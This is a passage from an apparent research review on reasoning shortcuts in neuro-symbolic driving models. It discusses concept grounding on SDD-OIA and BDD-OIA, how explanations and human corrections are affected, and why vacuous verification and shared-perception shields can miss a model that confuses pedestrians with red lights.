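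New combinations of concepts are not unusual. One of the 21 concepts follows from four others, but the remaining 20 can combine in more than a million ways, counting impossible scenes, and 6,820 training images can cover less than 1 percent of them. The ordinary test set probably contains new combinations too, yet the plain network scored 0.93 on it. If an input shift explains most of the network's drop in score on the emergency images, those images must therefore differ from the training images in some more damaging way.

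The drops in score for DeepProbLog (0.18) and Logic Tensor Networks (0.10) are the most relevant to rule change, because an engineer can give these models the emergency rule directly. Assuming both models used that rule in the test, the drops could come from concepts that were already wrong on familiar scenes, concepts that went wrong on the new scenes, or both. The scores don't show how much each contributed.

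None of the five models had a concept F1 above 0.61, so the experiment had no correctly grounded model as a control. Researchers could train one with concept labels, which the generator produces automatically. If that model read the emergency scenes correctly and followed the new rule, it should keep its label score. If its score also fell, the drop would measure the effect of the new images.

An even simpler check needs no new training. Since the true concepts are known, a researcher can work out the right action for each of the 1,000 emergency images under the ordinary rules. Testing the models against those answers would measure the effect of the input shift alone. The researcher could then keep the same images and switch both the rules and the answers to the emergency version, which would isolate the effect of the rule change. For a predictor with fixed rules, this second step would show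 directly how much its wrong concepts reduce accuracy.

### Unsafe errors and needless stops

An average F1 over four actions doesn't show whether a vehicle stopped at an empty junction or drove into a crossing. The published scores can't distinguish these two errors.

The four-scene example shows how much this can hide. The figures in the next table are calculated as if each scene made up a quarter of the emergency test. F1 is the average of the scores for "go" and "stop", and the last two columns give shares of all scenes.

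| Concepts | Rule applied | Label F1 | Needless stops | Unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Emergency | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| All correct | Ordinary | 0.73 | 25% | 0% |
| Every hazard read as a pedestrian | Emergency | 0.73 | 25% | 0% |
| Lone pedestrian read as a red light | Emergency | 0.73 | 0% | 25% |

Label F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.73 for three of the four models. One has perfect concepts but was never given the new rule. Another has wrong concepts that make it stop too often. The third drives at a pedestrian in a quarter of all scenes. Label F1 alone therefore cannot distinguish correctly grounded concepts from wrong ones, or a nuisance from a serious danger.

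The emergency rule also changes the turning labels, so an error on "left" could mean a turn into an obstacle or a missed chance to turn. A useful safety report would count these two errors separately for each action and include how often a pedestrian was present when the vehicle wrongly went ahead.

*RedLight-VLA* (2026) tested several ways of training a driving policy to follow traffic lights, and it reports overrunning red lights separately from stopping at green ones. Two of the trained versions overran red lights less often but stopped more often at green. Of these two, the full version, which also emphasised moving off at green, had fewer false stops than the simpler one.

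Displacement, the distance between the planned path and the one actually driven, is a more general measure of driving quality, but it did not reveal this trade-off. It improved by similar amounts in scenes with and without traffic lights. Only the separate counts of red-light and green-light errors showed that the policies had become more cautious. The results come from a single dataset and were reported without uncertainty estimates, so they are weak evidence about which training change caused the caution, but better evidence that counting the errors separately is useful.

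### Driving tests since 2024

No later study appears to have repeated the five-model comparison under the emergency rule. Andolfi and Giunchiglia, whose labelled prototypes greatly improved digit reading, also used a driving task from rsbench, but it was based on the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, for which rsbench provides no emergency test. It is therefore still unknown whether prototypes would protect a vehicle when its rules change.

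Chen and colleagues returned to SDD-OIA but kept its rules fixed. They tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, could keep applying a given rule when the images changed. Their main experiments used three simpler tasks from the same suite: adding numbers, finding the exclusive-or of several binary digits, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. After training on images with few objects, the models did well on similar images but failed on images with more objects, even though the rule was the same and the prompt stated it.

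Their alternative, VLC, separates perception from reasoning. A vision-language model first names the concepts in the image, guided by a few examples in its prompt. A program then converts the rule into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" operations, which calculates the answer from those concepts. On the three simpler tasks, VLC was consistently more accurate on unfamiliar images than the other methods, including two that also separated the steps but used a language model or generated code for the reasoning.

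VLC avoids the usual cause of reasoning shortcuts because its concept recogniser isn't trained on the final answers. The correct "stop" and "go" labels therefore can't push it to confuse pedestrians with red lights, although it can still do so for other reasons. An engineer could also change the rule just by building a new circuit, but Chen and colleagues don't test this. Their experiments show that exact rules help when inputs shift, but not how well the recognised concepts would work under different rules.

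In these experiments, larger vision-language models recognised concepts better but did not necessarily reason with them better. A model could therefore identify the pedestrian and the red light correctly and still fail an emergency test because it applied the wrong rule, which is the opposite of failing because of a reasoning shortcut. Separate scores for concepts and actions would distinguish the two failures only if both scores came from the same emergency images.

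*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to that kind of scoring. It tests models that produce both a written explanation and a planned path for the car, using real driving scenes with inserted hazards that should affect both outputs. An automated judge scores each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: whether it recognises the hazard and states a suitable reaction, whether it changes the planned path, and whether the explanation, path and hazard fit together. Human annotators scored examples on the same scale.

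This is a test of input shift because it adds new hazards without changing the traffic rules. Its scoring would also suit an emergency test well because it scores the path and the explanation separately. A model that stopped for an inserted pedestrian but reported a red light should score well on the path and badly on the explanation. That difference would reveal the wrong concept under ordinary rules, before anyone relied on that concept in an emergency.

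## Real dashcam images and pre-trained vision models

A graphics program can label the concepts in the images it draws, but people have to label real images by hand. BDD-OIA, the set of dashcam images that SDD-OIA imitates, has such labels, so researchers can check a model's concepts on real streets. DeepProbLog predicts the right actions on these images fairly well, even though it recognizes the concepts poorly. Reasoning shortcuts explain only part of the low concept scores. The best-known example of a shortcut, a pedestrian mistaken for a red light, is a constructed case rather than a measured result.

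### What the annotators marked

*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset drawn from a larger collection of driving videos. It contains 22,924 five-second clips, each showing more than five vehicles and at least five pedestrians or riders. Online workers marked which of the four actions were possible and which of 21 reasons explained why. Models usually take the last frame of each clip as input. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 22,835 such frames, with 16,028 for training, 2,259 for validation and 4,548 for testing.

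The 21 concepts are these reasons, so they don't simply record what is in the picture. The average image shows eight pedestrians, but according to the published counts, workers marked a person as an obstacle only 163 times. People on the pavement give a driver no reason to stop. A network that reported every visible pedestrian would therefore be wrong most of the time by BDD-OIA's standard, even though it would be using the word correctly. (The same table has 5,255 riders as obstacles and only 233 cars, so some of its rows may be in the wrong order.)

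The counts are also very uneven. Workers marked a green light 7,805 times, but they marked seven of the 21 concepts fewer than 500 times each, or in at most about 2 percent of the images.

### Good actions from poor concepts

In their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues used only DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, because it was the only one of their three model families that guarantees that actions follow the rules. An object detector turned each frame into 2,048 numbers, and a small network predicted all 21 concepts together from those numbers. This design lacks the protection that processing each digit separately gives in some digit tasks.

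The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs. CBM-AUC is an earlier concept bottleneck model that learns extra, unnamed concepts alongside the 21 named ones.

| Model and training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, with a reward for spreading its readings | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
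| DeepProbLog, with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only, then the rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

A model trained on actions alone scored 7 points higher on actions and 21 points lower on concepts than an extractor trained only on concept labels. A developer who chose among the DeepProbLog models by action score would pick one of the two that were worst at predicting concepts.

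The model's confidence also doesn't show that its concepts are wrong. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of 72 and a concept F1 of 34 on the same data, with a calibration error of 84 points across the concepts. The BEARS ensemble cut this error to 58 points, and from 75 to 14 points for the concepts used to choose between going forward and stopping.

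### Many scenes with the same reading

The 2023 study also has confusion matrices for whole combinations of concepts in the training images. For some action labels, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination of concepts for all the different scenes with that label.

Marconato and colleagues counted 280 concept vectors that lead to "stop" under the rules (the later analysis of value symmetries implies 250). The model can report the same one for every "stop" scene and still get every action right.

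When the team added concept labels, the predictions matched the true combinations much better for every action except turning left. This comparison is the best evidence for reasoning shortcuts on real images. The 2,048 numbers were the same in both cases, so they must have contained concept information that training on actions alone did not use. The merging fits the earlier extrapolation from Xu's digit experiments, which suggested that training on labels would favour merging hazards over swapping them.

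It is not a textbook shortcut, though, because a label F1 of 71 is well short of perfect.

### Pedestrians and red lights

None of this establishes that the model mistook pedestrians for red lights. In the 2023 study, that confusion appears only in the constructed ambulance example, and the BEARS paper also uses it as an illustration. The overview by Marconato and colleagues derives it from the simplified task with three concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* analyses all 21 concepts, but uses eight symbolic samples written by hand instead of images. These arguments prove that the rules allow the confusion, but they don't show how often a trained model makes it. The 2023 matrices compare whole combinations of concepts, not single concepts.

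The merging makes the confusion plausible. Workers gave a traffic light as a reason in 5,381 cases, compared with 10,432 images labelled "stop". If a model reported a lone red light for every "stop" scene, it would be right about the light roughly half the time and would mistake every pedestrian in the road for a red light. If it reported "car ahead" by default instead, it would recognise neither red lights nor pedestrians.

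Anyone with the trained model and the annotations could measure this, but not very precisely. If 163 is the right count for people as obstacles, the test set should contain only about 32 of them.

### Why the concept scores are so low

Concept labels raised concept F1 from 39 to about 60, which is still about 40 points below a perfect score. Reasoning shortcuts can't easily explain the remaining gap, because concept labels remove the ambiguity that causes shortcuts.

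Song and Hoehndorf found the same pattern in a simpler version of the task. They merged the 21 concepts into six (red light, green light, pedestrian, rider, vehicle ahead and clear path) and reduced the actions to stopping and going. DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.31 with action labels alone, and a model with full concept labels reached only 0.46. Full concept labels gave 0.99 on digit addition, so the low driving score with full labels comes from the driving data or the image features, not the general method. As a rough estimate, missing concept labels explain a third of the shortfall in the 2023 study and a fifth here.

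Rare concepts account for some of the rest. Suppose a concept occurs in 163 of 22,924 images. A model that finds 90 percent of those cases and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other images will find 147 real cases but raise 228 false alarms, so its F1 for that concept is 0.55. The average F1 gives this concept as much weight as green lights.

Poor annotation accounts for more. According to Marconato and colleagues, many images labelled "turn left" have none of the concepts that would permit a left turn. In the counts from 2020, workers marked the three reasons that permit a left turn 1,404 times in total, but at least 5,064 images are labelled "turn left". If those figures are right, at least 72 percent of these images have no marked reason for the turn. Workers marked the corresponding reasons for turning right 12,264 times, more than enough for the 5,470 images labelled "turn right".

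Other researchers also had trouble with the annotations. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations, leaving 11,300 images, about half the full set. Song and Hoehndorf looked for general rules that the annotations of the original 21 concepts obeyed and found none reliable enough to use.

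Bad annotations may also explain why concept labels lowered the label score from 71 to 68. If the annotations for a left turn are all negative, a model that reproduces them must predict that the turn is impossible, so it is scored wrong when the label is "turn left". In the six-concept version, the stopping rule and the stop labels agree on 97 percent of images, and full concept labels did not lower accuracy (77.0 percent, compared with 76.6). The two studies differ in other ways, but they suggest that correct concepts and correct actions conflict mainly where the annotations are wrong.

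Even so, the six-concept experiments confirm that action accuracy is a very poor guide to whether a model has learned the right concepts. Song and Hoehndorf's own method makes implausible combinations, such as a red and a green light together, less probable without ruling them out. It reached a concept F1 of 0.36. Removing a normalising term from its training objective reduced concept F1 to 0.11 but lowered action accuracy only from 76.8 to 76.6 percent.

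### Reuse on real images

BDD-OIA has no test with changed rules, so we can only infer that these concepts would fail under an emergency rule. The inference is strong for a model that predicts the same concepts for every "stop" scene, because in an emergency the same concepts can't be right for both a lone red light and a lone pedestrian. We can't tell from the published matrices whether such a model would stop needlessly or drive at people.

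Researchers could test this with the existing images by using the annotated concepts to work out the right action for each of the 4,548 test frames under an emergency rule, then giving the model the same rule and comparing its actions with the right ones. Since the images would not change, an input shift could not explain a drop in the score, whereas in SDD-OIA it could. Gaps in the annotations would limit conclusions about turning left much more than conclusions about stopping.

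Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that their labelled prototypes significantly improve concepts on BDD-OIA as well as on digits. But BDD-OIA can only confirm this under the ordinary rules, so the remedy would still need to be tested under changed ones. All these experiments used stored images, so they are not evidence about deployed vehicles or other products.

### Asking a pre-trained model instead

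Developers can also get the concepts from a pre-trained model, as in Chen and colleagues' VLC, instead of training the concept extractor on action labels.

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) make the general case for this approach, which they call neuro-symbolic prompting, in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They argue that training a special network for each task is less and less worth the computation as general models improve, that networks memorise quirks of small data sets, and that networks learn wrong concepts when trained on a program's final answers.

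One study compared prompted models with two trained neuro-symbolic systems on five tasks. The best prompted model was more accurate than the best trained system by 39 points on questions about family relationships in a text and by 15 points on questions about rendered objects. The best trained system was ahead by 11 points on sums of five digits, 25 on handwritten arithmetic and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. Slightly noisy images reduced accuracy less with prompting. On handwritten arithmetic, 3 percent noise lowered the trained system's accuracy by 21 points and the prompted model's by 6.

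Stein and colleagues then looked at questions that the trained system got right and the prompted model got wrong. If the trained system had learned the concepts better, its concepts should usually have been correct on these questions. They were correct on none of the questions about family relationships, 14 percent of those about rendered objects and 16 percent of those about leaves. Much of the trained system's advantage on these questions therefore came from wrong concepts that happened to give the right answer.

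The figure for leaves is less certain than the other two because it depends on human judges. Most of them rejected the trained system's description of a leaf's edge or shape, but they often disagreed with one another, and on texture they agreed barely more than by chance. Some of the wrong concepts arose because the program was imperfect, so that only a wrong reading could produce the right answer. This differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the rules are correct.

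### How good the borrowed concepts are

Concept annotations from pre-trained models can also be wrong. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such annotations with reference annotations. On photographs of birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 97 percent and a recall of 90 percent. On celebrity faces, these fell to 56 and 54 percent. On simple rendered shapes, the best model, CLIP, reached only about 30 percent on both. The models' training data must have included plenty of colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered images were too unlike that data.

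They also trained concept bottleneck models on these annotations. Each cell in the table gives label F1 and then concept AUC, the probability that a model scores an image with the concept higher than one without it.

| Images | Reference annotations | CLIP | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
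| Birds | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The CLIP-based models predicted the labels about as well as models with reference annotations, but their concept predictions were far worse. Random scores should give an AUC of about 0.5, so values well below that are odd, and the comparison between columns is more reliable than the absolute figures. Label and concept performance were also mismatched in simulated driving, where the CLIP-based model's performance dropped the least under the emergency rule even though it had the lowest concept F1.

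A concept bottleneck can predict labels well here because its last step is learned. That step can use any information about the label that the concept scores contain, whatever the concepts are called. Debole and colleagues measured this leakage on a scale from 0 to 1. On faces, it was 0.41 with reference annotations, 0.53 with CLIP and 0.92 with Grounding DINO.

With fixed rules, a bad concept is more likely to cause a wrong action that shows up in an ordinary test, because the rules apply to whatever the model labels "red light". The exception is an error that doesn't change the action, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a red light, since the car should stop for both.

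The average BDD-OIA image shows eight pedestrians, so if a developer asks a pre-trained model whether there is a pedestrian, the correct answer will usually be yes. A rule that stops the car for any pedestrian would then keep it stationary almost all the time. The developer has to ask instead whether someone is in the car's way, which is harder to judge from one frame. Training on action labels at least pushes a network to respond to the people who matter for driving, even if it doesn't teach the network to distinguish them from red lights.

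Debole and colleagues tested CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, and noted that larger models might do better. Vision models have improved a great deal since then, so the best current ones probably have lower error rates. In October 2026, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues still warned in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* that widely used open-weight models can struggle to identify symbols in data. They based this on earlier work, including Debole and colleagues' study, and avoided the problem in their own experiments by giving the models a complete list of the variables and their meanings.

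## Consequences for explanations, verification and safety

A concept with the wrong meaning does harm only when someone relies on its name. People rely on concept names when they read an explanation, correct the concepts a model detects in an image, or write a safety property in terms of "pedestrian" and "red light". Marconato and colleagues warned in 2023 that reasoning shortcuts compromise interpretability and verification, and their later overview illustrates both problems with constructed examples. There are fewer measurements, and most come from studies of people using concept bottleneck models or other kinds of explanation, so they provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

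### Faithful to the model, false about the scene

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing with no traffic light, and the car uses the extractor that labels every hazard as a red light. The extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian, the rule gives "stop", and the car correctly stops. If a passenger asks why, the system traces the decision back to the concept that produced it and reports that there is a red light.

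Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output, and this one does. Switching off the red-light concept would change the decision to "go", while changing the green-light concept would make no difference. The explanation is false only as a description of the street. As Marra and colleagues point out, such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but don't explain how the network produced its symbols. A heatmap of the pixels behind the red-light concept could help explain that, since it should highlight a person.

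The usual measures of explanation quality would miss the error. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and much of the field uses the word the same way. By that definition, an explanation that cites the imaginary red light would be fully correct, because the model did reason from it.

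The readable name makes the error harder to suspect. If the display showed "C2 = yes", the passenger would have to find out what C2 responds to before drawing any conclusion. "Red light" seems to need no such investigation, although the designer chose the name before training and nothing in training checked it. The reason is also plausible, because cars do stop at red lights and the car did the right thing. Models with unnamed concepts have an advantage here, because users must compare the concepts with annotated images before they can interpret them, and that comparison can expose a concept that mixes two things. This point about names is an argument from how such displays work, not an experimental finding.

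### How people react to a wrong reason

When a model relies on a shortcut that misidentifies what is in a familiar scene, it makes the right decision for the wrong reason, and people seem to be bad at noticing this. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, cites earlier work in which most participants didn't immediately doubt a correct decision that came with a flawed explanation, but tried to reconcile the two.

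*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found something similar with language models' written reasoning. Participants who missed an error in the reasoning trusted the model about as much as they did when the reasoning was sound. Their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether they agreed with the verdict. Similarly, a passenger who can see the pedestrian will agree with the car's decision to stop, and so might trust a faulty explanation of it.

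Wrong explanations can also do lasting harm. Baer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people classified birds with the help of an AI. Explanations that contradicted the picture lowered people's accuracy, especially among non-experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, wrong explanations left people worse at the task when they later did it alone. The explanations in both experiments were wrong about the picture, as they would be if a model relied on a shortcut. But the experimenters made them wrong on purpose, so the size of the effect may differ for explanations that are wrong because of a shortcut.

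Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted sections of a curve. Some predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Someone who rides in the shortcut car every day could likewise learn to predict every stop and still be wrong about why the car stops.

### Correcting concept values by hand

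Many concept-based models let a person override a concept, after which the model recomputes its answer. Marra and colleagues list such corrections as one remedy for mismatched meanings.

When a model relies on a shortcut, correcting only some of its errors can turn a right decision into a wrong one. At the crossing, the model is right to stop, but it lists a nonexistent red light and omits the pedestrian. If an observer removes only the red light, no hazard is left on the list, and the rule gives "go" with a person in the road. To keep the decision right, the observer also has to add the pedestrian, preferably first.

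Under the emergency rule, the uncorrected car drives on. Removing the red light changes nothing, but adding the pedestrian makes the car stop. The correction repairs only one image, and the extractor will misread the next pedestrian the same way unless someone retrains it.

All this assumes that people make the corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested this in two studies with 705 participants (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026). Each participant classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Some saw the model's answer and six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and could change the concepts.

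These participants changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the correct ones in the emails, and 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones in the photographs. The instructions for the sparrow task asked them to fix any features they disagreed with, even if they agreed about the species. About a third of the participants never changed anything. If everyone saw a similar share of wrong concepts, the others changed about a third of the wrong ones in the emails and half of those in the photographs.

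Some people who leave an error in place may have noticed it and not bothered to fix it. There is also some evidence that wrong concepts make people trust a model less. Participants who had used the correction feature were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice than those who saw only the model's answers. Further exploratory analyses are consistent with the idea that frequent concept errors make people discount a model's predictions. A driver might therefore come to distrust a car that keeps reporting red lights that aren't there, and might then override it when it is right to stop. An accident investigator who had only a log of the concepts could not check them against the road.

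In the sparrow task, participants did better on photographs for which they changed a concept (88 percent right) than on the others (79 percent). In the email task, the two figures were nearly the same (82 and 83 percent). Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts need to be easy to verify for people to benefit. "Pedestrian" and "red light" should be easy to verify for anyone who can see the street.

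*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller experiments with 12 participants who had dermatology expertise and 104 people playing blackjack. The experts' corrections mostly made the concepts more accurate or left them about as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses did not improve overall. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models did not use the concepts as the participants expected. The experiments had too few participants to establish how large the effect is, but they suggest that meaning can also go wrong when a model uses its concepts to make a prediction.

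### When the model also learns its rules

A concept bottleneck model normally learns the step from concepts to labels, and it can adapt that step to wrong concepts. Correct concepts may then produce wrong answers. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe this as a joint reasoning shortcut, in which the model predicts the training labels perfectly but its concepts, its learned rules or both have the wrong meaning.

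One of their tests nearly measures what perfect human correction would achieve, although they don't present it that way. They trained models without concept labels, matched each model's unnamed concepts to the true ones as well as they could, and then fed the true values into the learned step. The table compares a concept bottleneck model's label F1 when it uses its own concepts with its label F1 when it uses the true ones.

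| Task | Own concepts | True concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Rendered objects, three classes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Dashcam images (BDD-OIA) | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The first task is a control, because its labels allow no joint shortcuts. In the second, giving the model the true concepts reduces its performance to about the level of guessing. In the third, correcting every concept would make a nearly perfect model useless.

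Part of these drops may come from the matching, which becomes unreliable when a model has merged several concepts into one. The score of 0.01 is also well below what guessing among three classes should give. It is therefore better evidence that the learned step had not adapted to the true concepts than of how badly a typical model would do. A predictor with fixed, correct rules does not have this problem, because it must give the right label if a person corrects all of its concepts.

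### Proving "if pedestrian, then stop"

Testing checks a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every possible input. For a driving network, the property is hard to state. To prove that the car stops for pedestrians, an engineer would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody can do.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed letting a second network supply the definition. They call it a specification network. In their example, f is the network that controls the car, g is a network that detects stop signs, and the property is

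if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x.

Their tool translates both networks into one logical formula, neuron by neuron. A solver then searches for an image that breaks the property, meaning one for which g outputs "yes" but f does not output "decelerate". The property holds if no such image exists. If the solver finds one, the engineers can study it as a counterexample.

The property could instead concern a pedestrian, with g as the pedestrian concept of a neuro-symbolic predictor. Marconato and colleagues describe this kind of reuse in their overview, with a concept extractor from a third party. If that extractor classifies every hazard as a red light, g never outputs "yes". The solver searches for an image on which g outputs "yes", so it finds nothing and the proof succeeds. The property holds vacuously, so the proof would succeed for any car, including one that never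 brakes.

A model can exploit the same loophole during training by satisfying its rules trivially without learning the intended concepts, which Takemura and Inoue call a "constraint satisfaction shortcut". For example, a network rewarded for obeying "if pedestrian, then stop" can comply by never detecting a pedestrian. Andreoni and colleagues had to block this kind of solution in their grid worlds.

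Engineers can guard against a vacuous proof by checking that g outputs "yes" on real pictures of pedestrians, which is an ordinary test of the concept with labelled images. Asking the solver for any input that makes g output "yes" isn't enough, because the solver may return pixels that look like noise.

A car that swaps the two concepts can pass the vacuity check if the check only tests whether g ever fires on real images. Under the emergency rule, the car stops if and only if its pedestrian concept is on. The property "if the pedestrian concept is on, the car stops" is part of that rule, so it holds whatever the concept responds to. The proof is correct, and it isn't vacuous because the swapped concept comes on at red lights, where the car stops. But when a pedestrian is alone in the road, the concept stays off and the car drives on towards them.

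The same is true when the extractor is unsure. Every concept vector that includes a pedestrian leads to "stop", so in DeepProbLog the probability of "stop" is always at least as high as the probability of a pedestrian. For a predictor with built-in rules, proving this property against its own concepts adds nothing to what the designer knew from writing the rule.

### Who defines "pedestrian"

Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably giving it a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could supply such networks as references.

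The next table shows how the result of checking "if g reports a pedestrian, the car stops" depends on the specification network, for two cars under the emergency rule. The results are worked out by hand and assume that each network treats all scenes of the same kind alike.

| Specification network g | Car with correct concepts | Car that swaps pedestrians and red lights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Proof | Counterexample (lone pedestrian) |
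| Reads every hazard as a red light | Vacuous proof | Vacuous proof |
| Swaps pedestrians and red lights | Counterexample (lone red light) | Proof |
| Reads every hazard as a pedestrian | Counterexample (lone red light) | Counterexample (lone pedestrian) |

Only the correct specification network gives the right verdict on both cars. The one that swaps the concepts rejects the safe car and approves the dangerous one.

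Training the specification network on different data won't necessarily make it correct. If both networks learn their concepts from "stop" and "go" labels under the ordinary rule, the labels leave the same ambiguity however different the images are, and both networks could learn the same mistake. The specification network has to learn from images in which someone has marked the pedestrians. It could then expose the swap under the emergency rule. The check would pass under the ordinary rule, because the car does stop for pedestrians, so engineers would have to repeat it whenever the rule changed.

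Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on small networks for handwritten digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign, with no pedestrians or shortcuts. One property required the main network to recognise a class whenever the specification network detected it. For digits, the tool found a counterexample in every case except one that ran out of time. For traffic signs, it proved the property for every network. The team believes that the low resolution of the sign images, 16 by 16 pixels, made this possible. The proofs would also have succeeded if the specification networks never detected anything, and the team reports no check for that. The proofs may well be meaningful, but the published results are not enough to tell.

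Xie and colleagues also found that the counterexamples to another property often looked like random noise. They got more meaningful ones by using an autoencoder, a network that reproduces familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, to limit the property to images that resemble the training data. A proof of the limited property no longer covers unfamiliar images, which is a problem if the model has a reasoning shortcut. If training never showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the proof might leave out the scenes in which the model is most likely to fail.

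### Shields that share the mistake

A shield is software that checks each action a system proposes against formal rules and blocks or replaces any that break them. According to Marra and colleagues, a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception.

Suppose the ambulance has a shield that forbids driving on when there is a pedestrian, but the shield uses the ambulance's swapped concepts. When there is only a pedestrian, the shield receives "red light, no pedestrian" and lets the ambulance drive on. When there is only a red light, the shield receives "pedestrian" and would block a safe move, but the ambulance has already decided to stop because it uses the same concepts and rule. The shield therefore never overrules the ambulance. Engineers who checked the logs would find no blocked actions and might take this as a sign of safety.

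A shield with its own pedestrian detector, trained on labelled pedestrians, would step in at the right moment. As with verification, the protection comes from a second source for what the concept means, here the labels, rather than from a second copy of the rule.

Marra and colleagues suggest that probabilistic guarantees may be necessary when perception is uncertain. For example, a shield could block "go" whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1 percent, which could help when the extractor is uncertain. But an extractor that is confident in a shortcut may give a real pedestrian a probability of 0.1 percent, and the shield would not block "go". DeepProbLog was badly overconfident about its concepts on real dashcam images.

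Shields can also run while a system is still learning by trial and error, to keep it from trying dangerous actions. With swapped concepts, the shield would allow experiments near pedestrians and forbid them at red lights. As in the verification examples, this failure is certain if a model has the swap, but neither kind of example shows how often trained models have it.

### The case for leaving shortcuts alone

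Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts are not a problem for users who want only accurate and valid labels from a predictor.

There are reasons to tolerate shortcuts. A shortcut is, by definition, as accurate on the training distribution as a correct model, so on familiar roads with the usual rule it causes no accident that correct concepts would have prevented. Some shortcuts, such as the complete swap, also give the right label for every new combination of concepts. Removing shortcuts costs money because someone has to label concepts or collect data for further tasks. On BDD-OIA, concept labels also slightly lowered the label score. Better explanations may not justify the cost either, since Marra and colleagues say explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough. Validity is also built into predictors such as DeepProbLog and holds even when the inputs change.

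All of this is correct, but validity only relates the model's label to the model's concepts, while a road authority cares about how the label relates to the road. In the notation used earlier, the model's label is b(a(g)), where g is the true scene, a(g) is the model's reading of it and b is the rule. A label that follows from a(g) is valid, but to obey the law it must follow from g.

On familiar data, a shortcut satisfies both conditions, because b(a(g)) = b(g). But the second condition holds only because the labels are accurate, which developers have to establish by testing, as they would for any neural network. When the rules or inputs change, accuracy can fall sharply while validity stays at 100 percent, so the ambulance's prediction is valid even when it drives at a pedestrian.

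Validity has some value even when the concepts are wrongly grounded. If the rules forbid "stop" and "forward" together, the model will never output both, but it can still output a command that satisfies the rules and is wrong for the scene.

### Who decides that the use won't change

The opposing view also depends on the rules and inputs staying the same. A rule change is usually deliberate, so someone can check the concepts first, but that person may not be the developer. Another company may buy the extractor for its ambulances, or a legislature may rewrite the traffic code, and neither will know which concepts the original labels left ambiguous.

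Inputs can change without anyone deciding to change them, and the change may look trivial. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model to tell whether the sum of two digits was odd. The training set had every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. Label F1 was 0.99 on the kinds of pair seen in training and 0.01 on the missing kind, although only the order of the digits was new.

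One joint shortcut that fits the training data would produce this failure. The model maps each odd digit to 1 and each even digit to 0, then subtracts the second value from the first. This correctly gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but gives −1 when the order is reversed.

Labels for all the concepts raised the score on the missing pairs to 0.40. Training the last step on the correct rule made no difference without concept labels, but the two together raised the score to 0.97.

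This result partly supports the opposing view. A predictor with addition built in could also read every digit as 0 or 1, but it would still give the right answer for the missing pairs, because this doesn't change whether a sum is odd. Fixed rules can make a shortcut harmless under an input shift that makes a model with learned rules fail. They don't always do so, since DeepProbLog failed on the unfamiliar sums in MNIST-Half.

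Developers who rely on a system's use staying the same can help keep it that way by releasing only the labels, keeping concept names out of displays and logs, prohibiting reuse of the extractor, and retesting the system before it goes to a new region or operates under a new rule. They would give up readable explanations and reusable concepts. If they show users the words "red light" or offer the extractor for other tasks, they are asking people to rely on what the concepts mean, and accurate labels alone can't justify that.
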